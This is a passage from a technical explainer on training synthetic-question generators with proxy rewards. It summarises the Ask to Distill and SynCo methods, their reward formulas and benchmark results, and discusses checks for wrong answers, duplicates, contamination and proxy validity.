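A rise in the student's scores doesn't show that the generator's answers are correct. SOAR's student improved even though most of the generated answers were wrong. Carefully checking 100 random examples is enough to estimate the share of correct answers to within about 10 percentage points. If a check of 300 random examples finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%.

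Duplicates can also raise scores, especially in short training runs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed them in two passes in *Ask to Distill*. They first dropped questions that shared at least 70% of their distinct tokens with another question. They then compared embeddings, which are vectors representing a text's meaning, and dropped any question whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with that of a question they had already kept. The developer should record how much each pass removes, because if half of a generator's 20,000 questions are copies, it has written only 10,000 distinct ones. A question that reuses another question's method in a new story can pass both checks, so someone also has to read a sample.

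Overlap with the feedback set is best measured as the increase over the untrained generator's overlap, since any two sets of algebra problems share some wording. The search should also cover the untouched test set, because a generator that memorised a public benchmark during its original training can reproduce problems from either half of it, which would inflate even the bottom-right figure in the table. If there are matches, the developer can delete them and train another fresh student on the rest to see how much of the gain remains.

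### Ask to Distill

Two systems from October 2026 use proxy rewards that don't require training a student on each candidate question. Sun and colleagues designed theirs for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer, a stronger model computes its own probabilities for each next token in that answer, and the student shifts its probabilities towards the stronger model's. This training doesn't require correct answers, so the generator writes only questions.

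To score a question, a frozen copy of the student answers it, and the frozen stronger model processes the answer. Each token in the answer gets the score

$$s_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

δ<sub>t</sub> measures how far the two models disagree about the next token, and δ<sub>ref</sub> is a level that 95% of tokens fell below in a trial with 200 questions. ω<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the stronger model gives to the student's 16 likeliest tokens. The distillation update directly adjusts only those 16. If the disagreement is 80% of δ<sub>ref</sub> and ω<sub>t</sub> is 0.9, the token scores 0.72. If ω<sub>t</sub> is 0.1, it scores only 0.08, because the stronger model mostly prefers tokens that the update would not reach.

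A question's reward is the sum of its token scores divided by the square root of the answer's length. One penalty lowers the reward by up to 30% for long answers, and another lowers it for questions worded like many others in the batch. The generator starts as a copy of the student and trains for 60 updates of 64 questions each. It then writes 20,000 questions, which Sun and colleagues filter before distilling the original student on those that remain.

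They tested six pairs of student and stronger model, three in mathematics and three in programming, with six benchmarks for each subject. They chose each student's checkpoint by its score on AMC23 in mathematics or LiveCodeBench in programming, and acknowledge that these scores are therefore not held out. The table averages the other five benchmarks in each subject. The fifth column uses questions from generators trained on other proxy rewards. These generators come from R-Zero in mathematics and from SQLM, a similar self-play method, in programming.

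| Student (stronger model) | Before | Untrained generator | Real questions | Other proxy | Ask to Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 23.3 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.8 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, mathematics | 33.4 | 42.3 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, mathematics | 52.9 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming (4B) | 30.1 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 40.3 |
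| Qwen3-4B, programming (30B) | 30.1 | 29.8 | 30.1 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 21.5 | 22.1 |

Ask to Distill comes first in every row, by several points with Qwen3-4B. For the 1.5B student, its lead over real questions is only 0.3 points, or 1.1 with AMC23 included. Each result is an average of three seeds, but the main comparisons don't include the spread, so the narrow leads are uncertain.

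The rewards use no held-out problems, so the generator has no feedback set to overfit. It could still overfit to the student, because each student in the table also did the scoring. Sun and colleagues show that the final distillation used about as many tokens as distillation on real questions, or fewer, but they note that this count excludes generating and scoring the synthetic questions. The method also needs a stronger model, which a developer working at the frontier may not have.

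### SynCo

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynCo*, instead reward the generator according to whether the student's answers are right or wrong. Generator and student both start as Qwen3-8B and train side by side. The generator receives a summary of the student's recent results and writes a problem with a solution and a final answer. A program rejects malformed and repetitive tasks, along with answers that independent solutions don't support. The student attempts each accepted task four times, and those attempts train the student and also set the generator's reward:

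$$r=G(q)\,G(\rho)\,T(\mu)$$

$$G(v)=\min\!\big(1,\max(0,\,2v-1)\big),\qquad T(\mu)=2\min(\mu,\,1-\mu)$$

The quality score is q, the reliability score is ρ, and μ is the share of the student's attempts that match the generator's answer. Suppose q is 0.95, ρ is 0.9 and one of four attempts matches. The factors for q, ρ and μ are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the reward is their product, 0.36. The reward is zero if either score is 0.5 or lower, no matter how well the difficulty suits the student. It is also zero if all four attempts match or none do. A rejected task earns −0.5.

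Both scores come from fixed rules, and the reliability score only measures whether the generator's solution agrees with its own final answer. A solution that is wrong throughout can still get a perfect reliability score, so the earlier check against independent solutions is needed to catch it.

In the comparison below, the frozen generator receives the same summaries but never trains. ScaleQuest-Math is a public collection of synthetic problems. Yang and colleagues took 2,940 problems from it, as many as the SynCo tasks that passed the checks. The last column leaves out the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, which have 30 problems each.

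| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average of eight benchmarks | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| R-Zero | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| ScaleQuest-Math | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| Frozen generator | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| SynCo | 78.7% | 78.9% |

Training the generator added 2.9 points, but more than half of that gain comes from solving four more AIME problems. Without AIME the gain is 1.6 points, and Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, the trained generator beat the frozen one by 1.5 points, which is some evidence that the training helps.

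It isn't clear that the reward produced this lead in the intended way. The reward favours tasks on which the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because under GRPO the student learns nothing from a task when all four attempts get the same result. Yet the share of such mixed-result tasks fell from 31.3% at the start of training to 9.5% at the end, as the student learned to solve most tasks every time. In the part of training where both versions had usable logs, the share was 14.5% with the trained generator and 13.7% with the frozen one, a difference of about one task in every four batches of 32.

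The student in these results trained alongside the generator. Yang and colleagues don't report training a fresh student on the finished set of tasks, and the three public collections they compare it with are all synthetic. Their experiments therefore don't show how the data would affect another student, or whether 2,940 real problems would have worked better.

### When a proxy reward is good enough

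Neither team trained a generator on measured gains for comparison, so their results show that a proxy can make a generator more useful, but not how much more measured gains would have helped. For a developer who only needs good data, the proxy is good enough if the fresh student's gain on untouched problems clearly beats the first three controls. Switching to measured gains makes sense only if the likely improvement is worth the extra student runs.

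Sun and colleagues compared their score with measured gains on real questions. For each of 1,500 questions, they gave the original student one update and measured how much closer its probabilities moved to the stronger model's on 128 other questions. The rank correlation between this movement and the question's average token score was 0.75. It fell to 0.40 after they controlled for answer length and the student's success rate and uncertainty, so these simpler measures could explain much of the correlation.

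They also sorted a larger pool of questions into fifths by score and trained students on each fifth with the same number of tokens. Average accuracy rose from 41.1% with the lowest fifth to 43.5% with the fourth, then fell to 43.1% with the highest. The drop may be noise, but training a generator on the score will push its questions toward the top of the range and beyond, where the evidence is weakest. None of these questions came from a trained generator.

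A developer can check whether the proxy score tracks student improvement by training a student on each of 30 batches of the generator's output and comparing the gains with the proxy scores. Thirty batches give only a rough estimate, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. The correlation may also weaken during training just because the generator's scores become more alike, so the developer should also compare average gains from early and late checkpoints. If the proxy score kept rising after the measured gain levelled off, the later training brought no measured benefit and the earlier checkpoint is safer to use.
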